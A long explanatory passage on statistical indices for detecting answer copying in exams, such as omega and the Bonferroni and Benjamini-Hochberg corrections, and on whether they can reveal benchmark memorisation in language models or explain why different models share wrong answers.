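With 100,000 pairs, an index whose true rate is 1 per 1,000 will usually show an observed rate between 0.8 and 1.2 per 1,000. Conditional omega with the normal approximation therefore kept to the intended rate in all 12 exams, while the exact version exceeded it every time. The exact calculation still depends on estimated probabilities, so the excess probably comes from errors in the response model. Unlike in the 40-item example, the normal approximation was more conservative here.

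Romero and colleagues measured power by taking the same pairs and replacing some of one pupil's answers, chosen at random, with the other pupil's. They discarded three versions that gave too many false positives and compared the other four. Conditional omega with the normal approximation had the highest power at every level of copying in all 12 exams.

They then applied this version to pupils who had sat in the same room. It generally flagged fewer pairs where government staff supervised the exam than where schools supervised it themselves. In most subjects it also flagged far fewer pairs in October, when only a third of the pupils took the same subject at the same time, than in May, when all of them did. Both differences would be expected if the index detects copying. Romero and colleagues caution that the groups may have differed in other ways, because the assignment of schools to the May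 and October exams was not random and the allocation of supervisors also looked uneven.

The false-positive rate among classmates could be higher than the table shows. Each room held pupils from one school, so pupils in different rooms had usually had different teachers. Two classmates who learned the same mistake from one teacher would agree more often than two pupils from different rooms, even without copying. Angoff's third SAT sample is a better check for such local similarities because it came from a single test centre believed to be free of cheating.

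### How much copying omega can detect

*The Empirical Power and Type I Error Rates* (Zopluoglu and Davenport, 2012) compared omega with the generalised binomial test on simulated answers, varying the abilities of the copier and the source. Sunbul and Yormaz report that the generalised binomial test was slightly more powerful, but that neither could detect small amounts of copying. Power reached 50% only when the copier took half of the answers from a source with an ability above 1, or 80% of the answers from a source with an ability above 2.

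Copying from an able source is harder to detect because most of the source's answers are correct, and a match on a correct answer is weaker evidence. The difficulty of the copied items matters for the same reason. Sunbul and Yormaz simulated an 80-item test with five options per item, in which each copier took 20 answers from a single group of items. They examined 100 pairs for each combination of abilities and used false-positive limits of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The table shows the lowest and highest power across these conditions.

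| Items copied | Power |
|---|---|
| Easy, low discrimination | 14–100% |
| Easy, high discrimination | 0–100% |
| Difficult, low discrimination | 93–100% |
| Difficult, high discrimination | 56–100% |

Omega detected copying least well when able candidates copied easy, highly discriminating items from other able candidates. Under the two-parameter model, a candidate of ability 2 has a 99% chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty −1 and discrimination 1.5. Copying 20 such answers from someone who got them all right produces only about 0.2 more matches than expected without copying. It also adds almost nothing to the candidate's score, so missing this copying does little harm.

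The false-positive rate was mostly near or below the limit, but it reached 11% for copiers with abilities between −1.5 and 0 paired with sources below 0. That figure is imprecise because each condition had only 100 pairs. In *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, Uçar and Doğan (2026) simulated classes of 150 candidates who took a 30-item test, and found that omega flagged more honest candidates than the generalised binomial test did under every condition. This may be partly because the normal approximation is less reliable on a short test.

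### Testing many pairs

A low false-positive rate per pair can still produce many false flags. Smith (2022), in *Approximation answer and response similarity analyses*, gives the example of an exam with 1,000 candidates, who form 499,500 pairs. Even a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 50 false flags.

The simplest way to reduce false flags is to compare fewer pairs. In a room of 30 candidates, there are 870 ways to choose a suspect and a source. If candidates can copy only from the person in front of them or on either side, at most 90 remain. With a false-positive limit of 0.1% per pair, the expected number of false flags falls from 0.87 to at most 0.09.

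Investigators can also make the limit stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons, so that the chance of even one false flag stays below the original rate. ETS has used it to set the values for its K index since 1996. The stricter limit reduces the power to detect copying. Lewis and Thayer (1998), in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, found that the corrected index had quite low power to detect substantial copying, even when the source had made relatively many mistakes.

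In *Defining error rates and power for detecting answer copying* (2001), Wollack and colleagues proposed holding the false-positive rate constant for each candidate instead of each pair. If that rate is 0.1% and a candidate could have copied from three neighbours, the limit for each comparison would be about 0.033%. A candidate with many neighbours is then no more likely to be falsely accused than one with few.

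The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with i/m times the acceptable share, and flags every pair up to the last one that falls within its limit. For example, suppose the four smallest probabilities among ten comparisons are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.019, the others are all above 0.2, and the acceptable share is 5%. The limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure flags all four pairs. Bonferroni would apply a limit of 0.005 to every pair and flag only the first.

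Romero and colleagues recommend this procedure for finding whole rooms in which pupils copied. In the form they use, its guarantee requires the tests on honest pairs to be independent. They doubt that the tests are independent in poorly supervised rooms, where many pupils have the same opportunity to copy. Comparisons that share a pupil are not fully independent either.

Another approach is to act only when a candidate matches several others. Smith tested this in a simulation where 200 of 1,000 candidates had advance knowledge of 80% of the items on a 50-item test. The simulation used an index related to omega that checks only whether both candidates were right or both were wrong. At a limit of 0.1%, the index flagged 41 of the 200 at least once, but also 85 of the 800 honest candidates. Requiring at least five flags left only two of the 200 and one honest candidate flagged.

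Uçar and Doğan reduced the number of comparisons by first screening for candidates whose own answers were unusual, then comparing only those candidates with their neighbours. In the condition where omega alone gave the fewest false positives, screening lowered the false-positive rate from 1.85% to 1% or less, depending on the method.

### The assumptions behind a flag

Omega gives correct probabilities only if the model accounts for every reason that honest candidates' answers match. Studying together, having the same teacher or using the same textbook can all break this assumption, and language models that learn from the same web pages may break it more severely. Even a small violation changes the probabilities a lot. If a shared background raises the chance of a match on each item in the 40-item example by 0.05, the expected number of matches rises from 18 to 20. Omega for 30 matches then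 falls from 4 to 3.3, and under the normal approximation, the probability of getting at least that many matches by chance becomes about 14 times as high.

The response model must also describe how people actually answer. The nominal response model treats each choice as a separate decision, but two candidates who run out of time and mark option C for all the remaining items will match on every one of them. Fitting the model takes a reasonably large sample. Monteiro, Silva-Pereira and Severo (2018), in *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students*, examined 30 exams at the University of Porto. They used one of Angoff's indices instead of omega or the generalised binomial test because some groups were too small to estimate item properties reliably.

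If many of the candidates used to fit the model have cheated, their answers distort the baseline. Suppose 5% of honest candidates choose a particular wrong option, but it appears in a leaked answer key and 20% of all candidates choose it. The model then overestimates how often honest candidates choose that option, so a match on it looks much less suspicious than it should. Calibrating the items on candidates tested before any leak avoids this problem.

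Finally, the suspect needs a plausible way to have obtained the source's answers, which a seating plan can show independently of the index. The Porto study found 151 suspicious pairs among 7,403 exam papers, after adjusting for the number of pairs compared. Seating plans were available for two courses, and all seven pairs flagged in those courses had sat next to each other. Monteiro and colleagues also argue that friends who study together would do so for most of their courses, so study habits should produce similar numbers of flags in every course of a given year, but the numbers varied.

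Without a seating plan or similar evidence, a match between two examinees' answers may have an explanation other than copying. Smith applied a simplified similarity index to 11,888 results from a computing certification exam. At a threshold of 1 in 100 million, chance should produce about one flag among the 71 million pairs, but the index flagged 14,639. That is far too many for chance, even if the approximation is poor at such low probabilities. The flagged candidates did not necessarily copy from one another, since many of them may have studied the same leaked questions.

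Some flags will also be due to chance. If an exam board compares 100,000 honest candidates with one neighbour each, about five or six will match as closely as the pair in the 40-item example. The probability that a flagged candidate is one of these depends on how common copying is and on what else is known about the case. *Statistical techniques for studying anomaly in test results* (He, Meadows and Black, 2018), a review for England's exam regulator, lists careless mistakes, lucky guesses and random answering among the innocent causes of unusual results. Uçar and Doğan recommend checking flags against video recordings and response times.

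Similar answers may not show who copied or whether the source knew, even when copying is almost certain. Colombia's exam agency therefore does not use the index to accuse individual pupils. When the index flags more than 60% of the pupils in a room as suspicious, everyone in the room has to retake the exam under stricter supervision.

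## Can omega compare a model with the answer key?

A model that has memorised a benchmark got its answers from a document rather than another candidate, so the natural way to apply omega is to treat the answer key as the source and the model as the suspected copier. When one candidate copies from another, the correct answers copied raise the copier's estimated ability, which makes the copying slightly harder to detect. This becomes a serious problem when the source is a correct key, because every match is then a correct answer.

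### Why omega comes out as zero

Under the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, this rise cancels out the extra matches exactly. Let xᵢ be 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let Pᵢ be its chance of getting it right at ability θ. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is the θ that makes the observed answers most probable, which means that it maximises

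Σ[xᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)]

As θ increases, log Pᵢ changes at a rate of 1 − Pᵢ and log(1 − Pᵢ) at a rate of −Pᵢ. The whole sum therefore changes at a rate of Σ(xᵢ − Pᵢ). At the maximum this rate is zero, so

Σxᵢ = ΣPᵢ

The left side is the number of correct answers, which is also the number of matches with the key. The right side is the expected number of matches. Omega's numerator is the difference between the two, so omega is exactly zero for every model, clean or contaminated, except those that get everything right or everything wrong, for which no finite estimate exists.

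Suppose a benchmark has 20 items of difficulty −1 and 20 of difficulty 1. A clean model of ability 0 should get about 20 of the 40 right. If it has memorised half the answers in each group, it gets about 30 right. Its estimated ability is then 1.35, and a test-taker of that ability should get 30 right, so omega is about 0. If we knew the true ability was 0, omega would be (30 − 20)/2.8, or about 3.6, which is enough to flag the model at the 0.1% limit.

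A different estimate of ability does not help much. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the most probable ability, assuming that abilities follow a standard normal distribution. Under the Rasch model, this assumption makes the difference between actual and expected matches equal to the ability estimate. In the example, the estimate falls to 1.17 and omega rises to 0.45, but a model that got 30 answers right without memorising any would get the same value. Wesolowsky's gamma, a rival index tested by Romero and colleagues, has the original problem because it fits each candidate's expected score to the actual one.

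### When items differ in discrimination

Benchmark items rarely fit the Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and their tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Under the two-parameter model, the maximum-likelihood condition becomes

Σaᵢ(xᵢ − Pᵢ) = 0

The unweighted sum no longer has to be zero, so omega can differ from zero, but its sign depends on which answers the model memorised. The table shows a benchmark of 40 items of difficulty 0, half with a discrimination of 0.5 and half with 2. The model has a true ability of 0 and would have got half of the memorised items right without memorising them.

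| Memorised answers | Correct answers | Expected, from the model's own score | Omega, from the model's own score | Omega, from true ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with low discrimination | 25 | 21.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 with high discrimination | 25 | 25.9 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 of each | 30 | 27.5 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

In the second row, memorisation makes omega slightly negative. The usual standard deviation is also too large, because it does not account for the ability estimate coming from the same answers. Correcting this raises omega to 2.2 in the first row and 1.6 in the third, both still well below the 3.09 threshold.

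The nominal response model also uses the wrong answers to estimate ability. Its estimate is the ability at which the total slope λ of the chosen options equals its expected value. For example, suppose a test consists of 40 copies of the four-option item in the table on the nominal model, where A is correct and C and D mainly attract weak candidates. A language model of ability −1 that has memorised half of the answers would get about 22 right, and would choose B seven times, C seven times and D four times. Its estimated ability would rise to about 1, so the expected number of matches would be 20.2 and omega would be only 0.6. With the true ability, omega would be 11.

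The wrong answers are more informative here than the matches. A test-taker of ability 1 who missed 18 of these items would choose C or D about seven times, and this model chose them 11 times. This suggests an unusual response pattern, but omega does not measure that.

### Ability from other items, or a key with errors

Omega can detect memorisation of a correct key if the ability estimate comes from other items that the model cannot have seen. It is less effective for strong models, which are expected to match the key on nearly every item anyway. On the 40 items of difficulty −1 and 1, a clean model of ability 3 should get 37.3 right. If a model of the same ability has memorised the entire key and scores 40, its omega is still only 1.7, and a clean model would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. Such a large gap between ability and item difficulty is realistic. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*,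 Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted an IRT model to 12 language models on 11 benchmarks. The best models had abilities well above 3, while item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.

The other solution is to use a key that contains errors, planted or accidental. Matching a wrong answer in the key does not raise the ability estimate the way matching a correct answer does. The nominal model suits this case well because fitting it requires only the options that test-takers chose, not the key.

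Suppose the key wrongly lists option C for ten items like the one above, and a model of ability 1 chooses C on four of them. If the chance of choosing C is 0.11 per item, the expected number of matches is 1.1 and omega is 2.9. The normal approximation puts the probability of four or more matches at about 0.2%, but it is unreliable with so few items, so the exact binomial probability of 1.8% should be used instead.

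### Human response probabilities

That result depends heavily on the figure of 0.11, which has to be estimated from a set of answers. Exam programmes have plenty of human data; *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation* (2026), for example, uses an average of about 2,860 responses per item, and at least 860 for each. Such data would help test a model only if models tended to choose the same wrong options as people.

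The evidence is against this. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 open models with human candidates on 1,053 four-option items in reading, US history and economics. The larger models tended to put almost all their probability on one option, while people's choices were more spread out. Even after Säuberli and colleagues adjusted the models' confidence to fit the human answers as closely as possible, only a few very large models, on one set of reading items, did significantly better than a baseline that made all wrong options equally likely.

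Item difficulty also differed between models and people. On the easiest set of reading items for learners of English, correlations between a model's confidence in the right answer and the share of people who chose it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history items for fourth-graders, models were more confident when the item was harder for people. The human data fit the models worst on the probabilities of the wrong options, which are needed to calculate omega.

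In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) fitted a Rasch-type model to the answers of 6,245 Korean adults about their digital skills, then had a language model answer as 1,300 invented people with matching demographics. On 12 of the 14 questions, the language model's answers varied much less around their expected values than the fit to human answers predicts. This suggests that human data can misstate the variance in omega's denominator as well as the expected number of matches. However, the questions were self-ratings with no correct answers, so the results do not show how models choose between wrong options.

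### Calibrating on other models

The alternative is to estimate the probabilities from other language models, but there are few of them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) used 29, so the observed success rate on an item could change only in steps of 3.4 percentage points. If 10% of models choose a particular wrong option, the standard error of the estimated share is 5.6 percentage points with 29 independent models, 2.8 with 114 and 0.6 with 2,860. Fitting the nominal response model also requires estimating three intercepts and three slopes for each four-option item, since only the differences between options matter.

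Small samples can make items look far more discriminating than they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other, and on another benchmark the figure was 38%. Adding assumptions that pull extreme values towards the average raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Without such assumptions, an investigator who relied on one half would treat some ordinary answers as highly improbable.

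Many of the models are also related. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. They note that the effective number of independent models is still lower than 114, because models share training data and methods. The effective number could be much lower. If, at a given ability, any two models' answers to an item correlate at 0.05, the 114 provide about as much information on that item as 17 independent models.

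A single ability may not describe a language model well either. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a statistical model that places language models and items in a shared space, where the distance between them affects the chance of a correct answer. Some items can therefore favour particular language models beyond what overall ability predicts. A language model trained mainly on chemistry could match the key on chemistry items more often than its general ability predicts, without having seen any of them.

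*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) comes closest to supplying the probabilities that omega needs. It extends the nominal model to account for how strongly a language model's probability is concentrated on its most likely option, any bias towards certain positions, and how it responds when an item is too hard. It also gets more information from each language model by using the probabilities of all the options instead of just the chosen answer, but this does not make related language models independent.

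### When the calibration models are contaminated

The calibration models may themselves have memorised the benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports a test of whether models can fill in hidden parts of MMLU items. Averaged over six leading models, it flagged 72.5% of the sampled items. This suggests that it would be hard to find a panel of recent models uncontaminated by MMLU, although the figure is not a count of memorised answers, because strong models can sometimes infer the hidden text.

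Suppose ten items have wrong answers in the key, and a suspect model gives six of those answers. If a clean model has a 0.1 chance of choosing each one, the expected number of matches is 1 and omega is 5.3. If half of the calibration models have memorised these answers, the estimated chance rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, the expected number of matches rises to 5.5, and omega falls to 0.3, so the suspect looks normal.

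The same figures could arise without any contamination. Perhaps 55% of models choose these answers because they share a misconception, while only 10% of people choose them. The human calibration would then wrongly flag the suspect, and the model calibration would correctly clear it. We cannot determine which calibration is right from the answers alone.

Models that finished training before the benchmark's release have not trained on its answers, but they are usually weaker than the model being tested. The investigator then has to extrapolate from their wrong answers to those of a stronger model, which may choose different wrong options.

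### Do high guessing parameters reveal contamination?

If contamination changed an item's properties in a recognisable way, investigators could remove the affected items before calibration. Zhou and colleagues found unusually high guessing parameters for a considerable number of items, which they interpret as indicating a risk of contamination. If 30% of weak models have memorised the answer to a four-option item and the rest guess, the guessing parameter c rises from 0.25 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.48.

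As evidence, Zhou and colleagues cite Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Position*. Zhuang and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and gave language models the answers, or hints, for one half. The guessing parameters (c) for those items were significantly higher. But they put this information in the prompt, so every model had it during the test. In training, only some models may memorise an answer, and the stronger ones may do so more often. The item could then look easier or more discriminating, with little change in c. Zhou and colleagues did not check their flagged items against any record of training data.

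Zhou and colleagues' estimates of c also depend on very few models. They deliberately included four weaker ones, which provide most of the information about how weak test-takers perform. If all four guessed at random on four-option items, at least two would be right 26% of the time, or on about 3,700 of MMLU's 14,042 items. The estimates of c changed little when Zhou and colleagues refitted them to random subsets of items, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.88, but they used the same 12 models each time, so lucky guesses would carry over from one fit to the next.

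Lucky guesses can also make a model's whole response pattern look suspicious. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), which covers medical benchmarks, weak models were the most likely to have anomalous patterns. Most of the weak results with at least three correct answers to very hard items fell below the threshold for a normal pattern. Either memorisation or guessing on enough items could explain this.

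Some items are easy to guess. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that the guessing parameter is useful when the wrong options are obvious, so that even weak test-takers do better than chance. Zhou and colleagues mention shortcuts and cues in an item's format.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, provide some support for this explanation. They fitted IRT models to the answers of more than 100 language models on translated versions of two benchmarks. Items with a high guessing parameter (c) in one language tended to have a high one in others, with an average correlation of about 0.35. This would make sense if c partly reflects an item's content, which translation preserves. The correlation does not rule out memorisation, since a model might memorise an answer in one language and recall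 it in another.

Contamination may be easier to see in an item's difficulty and discrimination. *BenchMarker* (2026), which looks for benchmark items on the web, found that contaminated items had lower values of both than other items, while items with shortcuts or writing errors had higher values. However, simple questions may be more likely to appear online in the first place, so low difficulty is not a reliable sign of memorisation either.

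A high guessing parameter (c) is therefore a reason to inspect an item, but it is weak evidence about whether any particular model has seen it. A better test would use models trained on a known number of copies of some items, as the Hubble models were, and check whether c rises for those items.

### Finding the errors in a key

Item response theory is more successful at finding wrong answers in a key, which are the items that omega needs. Land and Bikel fitted a four-parameter model to 114 language models on seven benchmarks with a total of 20,986 items. The extra parameter d is a ceiling on the chance of matching the key, however able the model:

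P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For each item, they compared how well the model fits with the ceiling, d, fixed at 1 and at 0. If a ceiling of 0 fits better, stronger models are more likely to reject the listed answer, which suggests it is wrong. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong answers in the key, according to GPT-5.4, which labelled them using several strong models' judgments. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

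Land and Bikel then looked for models that matched the wrong answers. The clearest case was Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, which developers use to score other models' answers. On benchmarks where the task is to pick the better response, it matched 78% of the suspect labels, compared with 38% for similar models.

Land and Bikel consider contamination a plausible explanation, since the developers trained the model on 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets that may overlap with the benchmarks. Other possible explanations are that the developers tuned the model too closely to these benchmarks, or that it favours the same superficial features as the people and programs that produced the labels. Because the training data are not public, Land and Bikel treat the result as a reason to investigate.

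No published work appears to apply omega to benchmark memorisation, and this comparison is the closest substitute. It shows that one model stands out from its peers, but it does not include an estimate of how often a clean model of the same ability would match each wrong answer. Other work on psychometrics and contamination addresses a different question. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), for instance, tests whether models can reproduce questions from well-known personality questionnaires.

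Omega can be used on Land and Bikel's list only if the list includes enough errors from a single benchmark. They flagged only six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, and these may not all be errors. Even if they were, a model with a 0.11 chance of choosing the key's wrong answer on each item would have to choose it on at least five of the six to be flagged at the 0.1% limit. The list will also miss errors that most strong models have memorised.

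### Testing the same model twice

Unlike a human candidate, who may remember questions from an earlier sitting, a language model starts afresh in each session unless the service stores earlier conversations or the developer trains on them. Investigators can therefore repeat an item many times, which is useful because a model's answers can vary. In an example from Zhuang and colleagues, ChatGPT gave four different answers to one question in five attempts. Setting the randomness of the output to zero does not fully remove this variation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did so and still had to allow for online services that gave different answers on repeat runs.

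Repeating an item makes the estimate of a model's usual answer more precise but adds no new items to the test. In the earlier example, a model matched four wrong answers out of ten, for an omega of 2.9. If it gives the same answers in ten runs, counting all 100 responses as independent raises omega to 9.3 without adding any evidence about memorisation. The investigator should average the runs for each item, then calculate omega from the ten items.

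Researchers can also reorder the options. Säuberli and colleagues asked each question four times, with every option appearing once in each position, and averaged the results, which evens out any preference for a particular letter. Reordering can also help show whether a model is following the letter or the text of an answer. If the model keeps choosing C after the wrong answer moves from C to A, it may have memorised the letter or may prefer C. If it switches to A, the text of the answer matters, but the model may either remember it from the key or have reached it by an ordinary mistake.

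### Open text and code

Many benchmarks ask for a number, a passage of text or a program instead of offering options. If an evaluator marks each response only as right or wrong, a comparison with the key has the same problem as before. Graded scores do not remove it. Zhuang and colleagues suggest the graded response model for tasks such as translation, where it gives the probability of reaching each score or higher:

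P(score ≥ m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₘ)))

Here bₘ is the difficulty of reaching score m. A translation close to the reference scores high whether the model translated well or remembered the reference, and the high score again raises the model's estimated ability.

An index like omega needs categories that distinguish between wrong answers. For numerical questions, each common wrong number can be a category, with one more for all other answers. Matching an unusual wrong number in the key would be stronger evidence than matching a wrong option among four, but the probability of that number is hard to estimate. If none of 114 independent models gives it, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.6%, at 95% confidence. If the models are so closely related that they count as only 17, the limit rises to about 16%.

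For code, the equivalent of a distractor is an arbitrary choice that the task does not require, such as the "edit_only" parameter in SWE-bench Verified or the order of two independent steps. Such a detail can reveal memorisation even when the reference solution is correct. To calculate an index, an investigator would have to list these details before seeing the suspect model's code, to avoid picking only the ones that match, and estimate how often clean models produce each one. Each program should count as one item because its details tend to occur together. For example, one naming convention can determine several names.

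## What does it show when two models give the same wrong answers?

A correct answer key is a poor source for omega because it contains no mistakes to copy. Other models make mistakes, so investigators could compare two models the way exam boards compare two candidates. But language models share many wrong answers, often for reasons unrelated to copying or memorisation.

### How often models share wrong answers

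Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards, using the questions both had missed. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option MMLU questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Average agreement there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was above chance for 97.5% of pairs on HELM and every pair on Hugging Face.

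A shared developer explained little of this. It added 2.2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture added another 7.6. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where each additional standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 points.

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, measured excess agreement on wrong answers, in standard deviations, for all pairs of 37 models on MMLU-Pro. The lowest value was 2.97 and the median was 13.15. These values are high partly because the models in each pair missed so many of the same questions, with a median of about 4,590. A pair at both medians would give the same wrong answer to those questions only about six percentage points more often than chance. Kim and colleagues found a much larger excess of 30 points, perhaps because the two studies used different models and test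 procedures.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 new four-option questions. They report that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is less remarkable if 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, because a question that only one model missed would then count as 100%, and two models picking wrong options at random would average 67%. The effect on majority voting is clearer. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

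When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option, the groups reflected the models' accuracy rather than their developer. Models would group by accuracy even if their errors were independent. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on about 81% of four-option questions, mostly because both are right, while two with 58% accuracy agree on about 40%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reduces the lack of independence to one number. The average correlation between two judge models' errors was φ = 0.391, so the k = 9 models provided about as much information as

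k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Some of this correlation simply reflects harder items, but the models also shared a bias towards the label "contradiction", which accounted for about half of the confusions on those 51 items.

### Why almost any pair would be flagged

Suppose two models both miss 200 four-option items and choose the same wrong option on 120 of them. If all wrong options were equally likely, we would expect 200/3, or about 67, agreements. The standard deviation is √(200 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 6.7, so 120 is eight standard deviations above the expected number. The exact probability of at least 120 agreements is roughly 1 in 100 trillion.

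Yet 120 agreements out of 200 shared errors is 60%, the average on HELM, so this pair is ordinary. At a false-positive limit of 0.1%, 88 agreements would be enough to flag a pair. With 2,000 shared errors, the required agreement falls to about 37%, which most pairs on HELM probably exceed. Correcting for the number of pairs hardly helps. The 71 models on HELM form 2,485 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 3.1 to about 4.9 standard deviations, still far below this pair's eight.

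The problem is the assumption that wrong options are equally likely. Suppose instead that, on each item, 75% of wrong answers go to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the last. Two independent models that both miss the item then agree with probability

0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595

which gives 119 expected agreements out of 200. The observed 120 is then no evidence of any connection between the models.

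### A chance-adjusted measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracies:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement c_obs is the chance that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all items. For one item it is Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), summed over the options o, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to each option. The expected agreement is

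c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1/(number of options − 1))

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of their accuracy, and 1 is the maximum. If only the chosen options are known, each counts as having probability 1.

Suppose the 200 shared errors come from a benchmark of 1,000 items on which each model has an accuracy of 70%. Both models are right on 600 items and give the same wrong answer on 120, so they agree on 720. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.52, so κ = (0.72 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.42. If the models had given the same wrong answer on only 67 of the 200 shared errors, as expected if they chose among the wrong options at random, κ would still be 0.31. Most of the similarity in this example comes from missing the same items, which item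 difficulty alone could explain.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench-Hard, and rose more strongly among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

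Confidence may explain part of it. Two copies of a model that always gives the right option a probability of 60% and divides the rest equally have a κ of 0. Two copies of a model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 60% of the time have a κ of 1. More confident models can therefore look more alike. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other similarity measures, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

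Errors in the answer key can also make accurate models look similar. Suppose that 3% of four-option items have a wrong key, and that models make mistakes independently and choose evenly among the wrong options. If two models each find the true answer half the time, they agree on 34% of the items marked wrong for both, and κ is 0.01. If they each find it 95% of the time, agreement rises to 89% and κ to 0.35, because most of the answers marked wrong for both are true answers to badly keyed items. The effect is smaller when models are far from solving a benchmark, as they were with the two that Goel and colleagues used.

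### What can cause a shared mistake

Two models may give the same wrong answer because some wrong options are tempting. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 four-option questions with records of students' answers. When a model missed a question, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time. When the smallest model was wrong, it chose the students' first, second and third most popular wrong options 52%, 33% and 16% of the time. Two models choosing independently with these probabilities would agree on about 40% of the questions they both missed. Agreement would be higher if the models' preferences vary from question to question, but wrong options that tempt both students and models probably explain only part of the 60% agreement on HELM.

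Models also favour certain answer options. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages, repeating each 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It sometimes still had a strong preference when shown only the options, without the question. On the Colombian questions, models tended to choose a concrete option when the correct answer was one like "none of the above".

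Two models may also share training text or a base model, or one may have trained on the other's outputs. On HELM, two related Llama models, one of which also handles images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

Finally, both models may remember a faulty answer key. The studies of shared errors could not have detected this, because they count an answer as wrong when it differs from the key, so a model that repeats a mistake in the key is marked right. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. On six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. The models' answers differed from the key, which is evidence that they were not repeating it from memory.

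These causes should leave different patterns:

| Cause | Where the shared answers should appear | On newly written items |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting option | Among most models that miss the item, and often among people | Equally common |
| Shared training text | Among models from any developer that trained on the same pages | Common if the item tests the same false belief |
| Common base model | Within one model family, on many subjects, including rarely chosen options | Equally common |
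| Training on another model's outputs | Between those two models, mainly on the subjects the outputs covered | Common on those subjects |
| Memory of a faulty key | Among models trained on the benchmark, where the key is wrong | Absent |

Students and lawyers wrote many of the Colombian questions between November 2025 and March 2026, after the release of some of the tested models, such as a version of Command R from August 2024. Mistakes that these older models share on those new questions cannot come from a memorised key. New questions do not show whether shared mistakes come from a common base model or from training on another model's outputs, because both leave habits that carry over. Telling these two causes apart may require documentation or access to the models' weights.

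### Choosing a fairer baseline

One fix is to estimate how tempting each option is from many models' answers, as omega does. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, did something similar with data from the same two leaderboards. They fitted an IRT model that treated every answer option as a separate item with its own difficulty, which gave 56,168 items for MMLU. The remaining correlations between language models were much smaller than with simpler baselines, and some became slightly negative. Treating the options as separate items is an approximation, since choosing one rules out the others. The nominal response model accounts for this directly.

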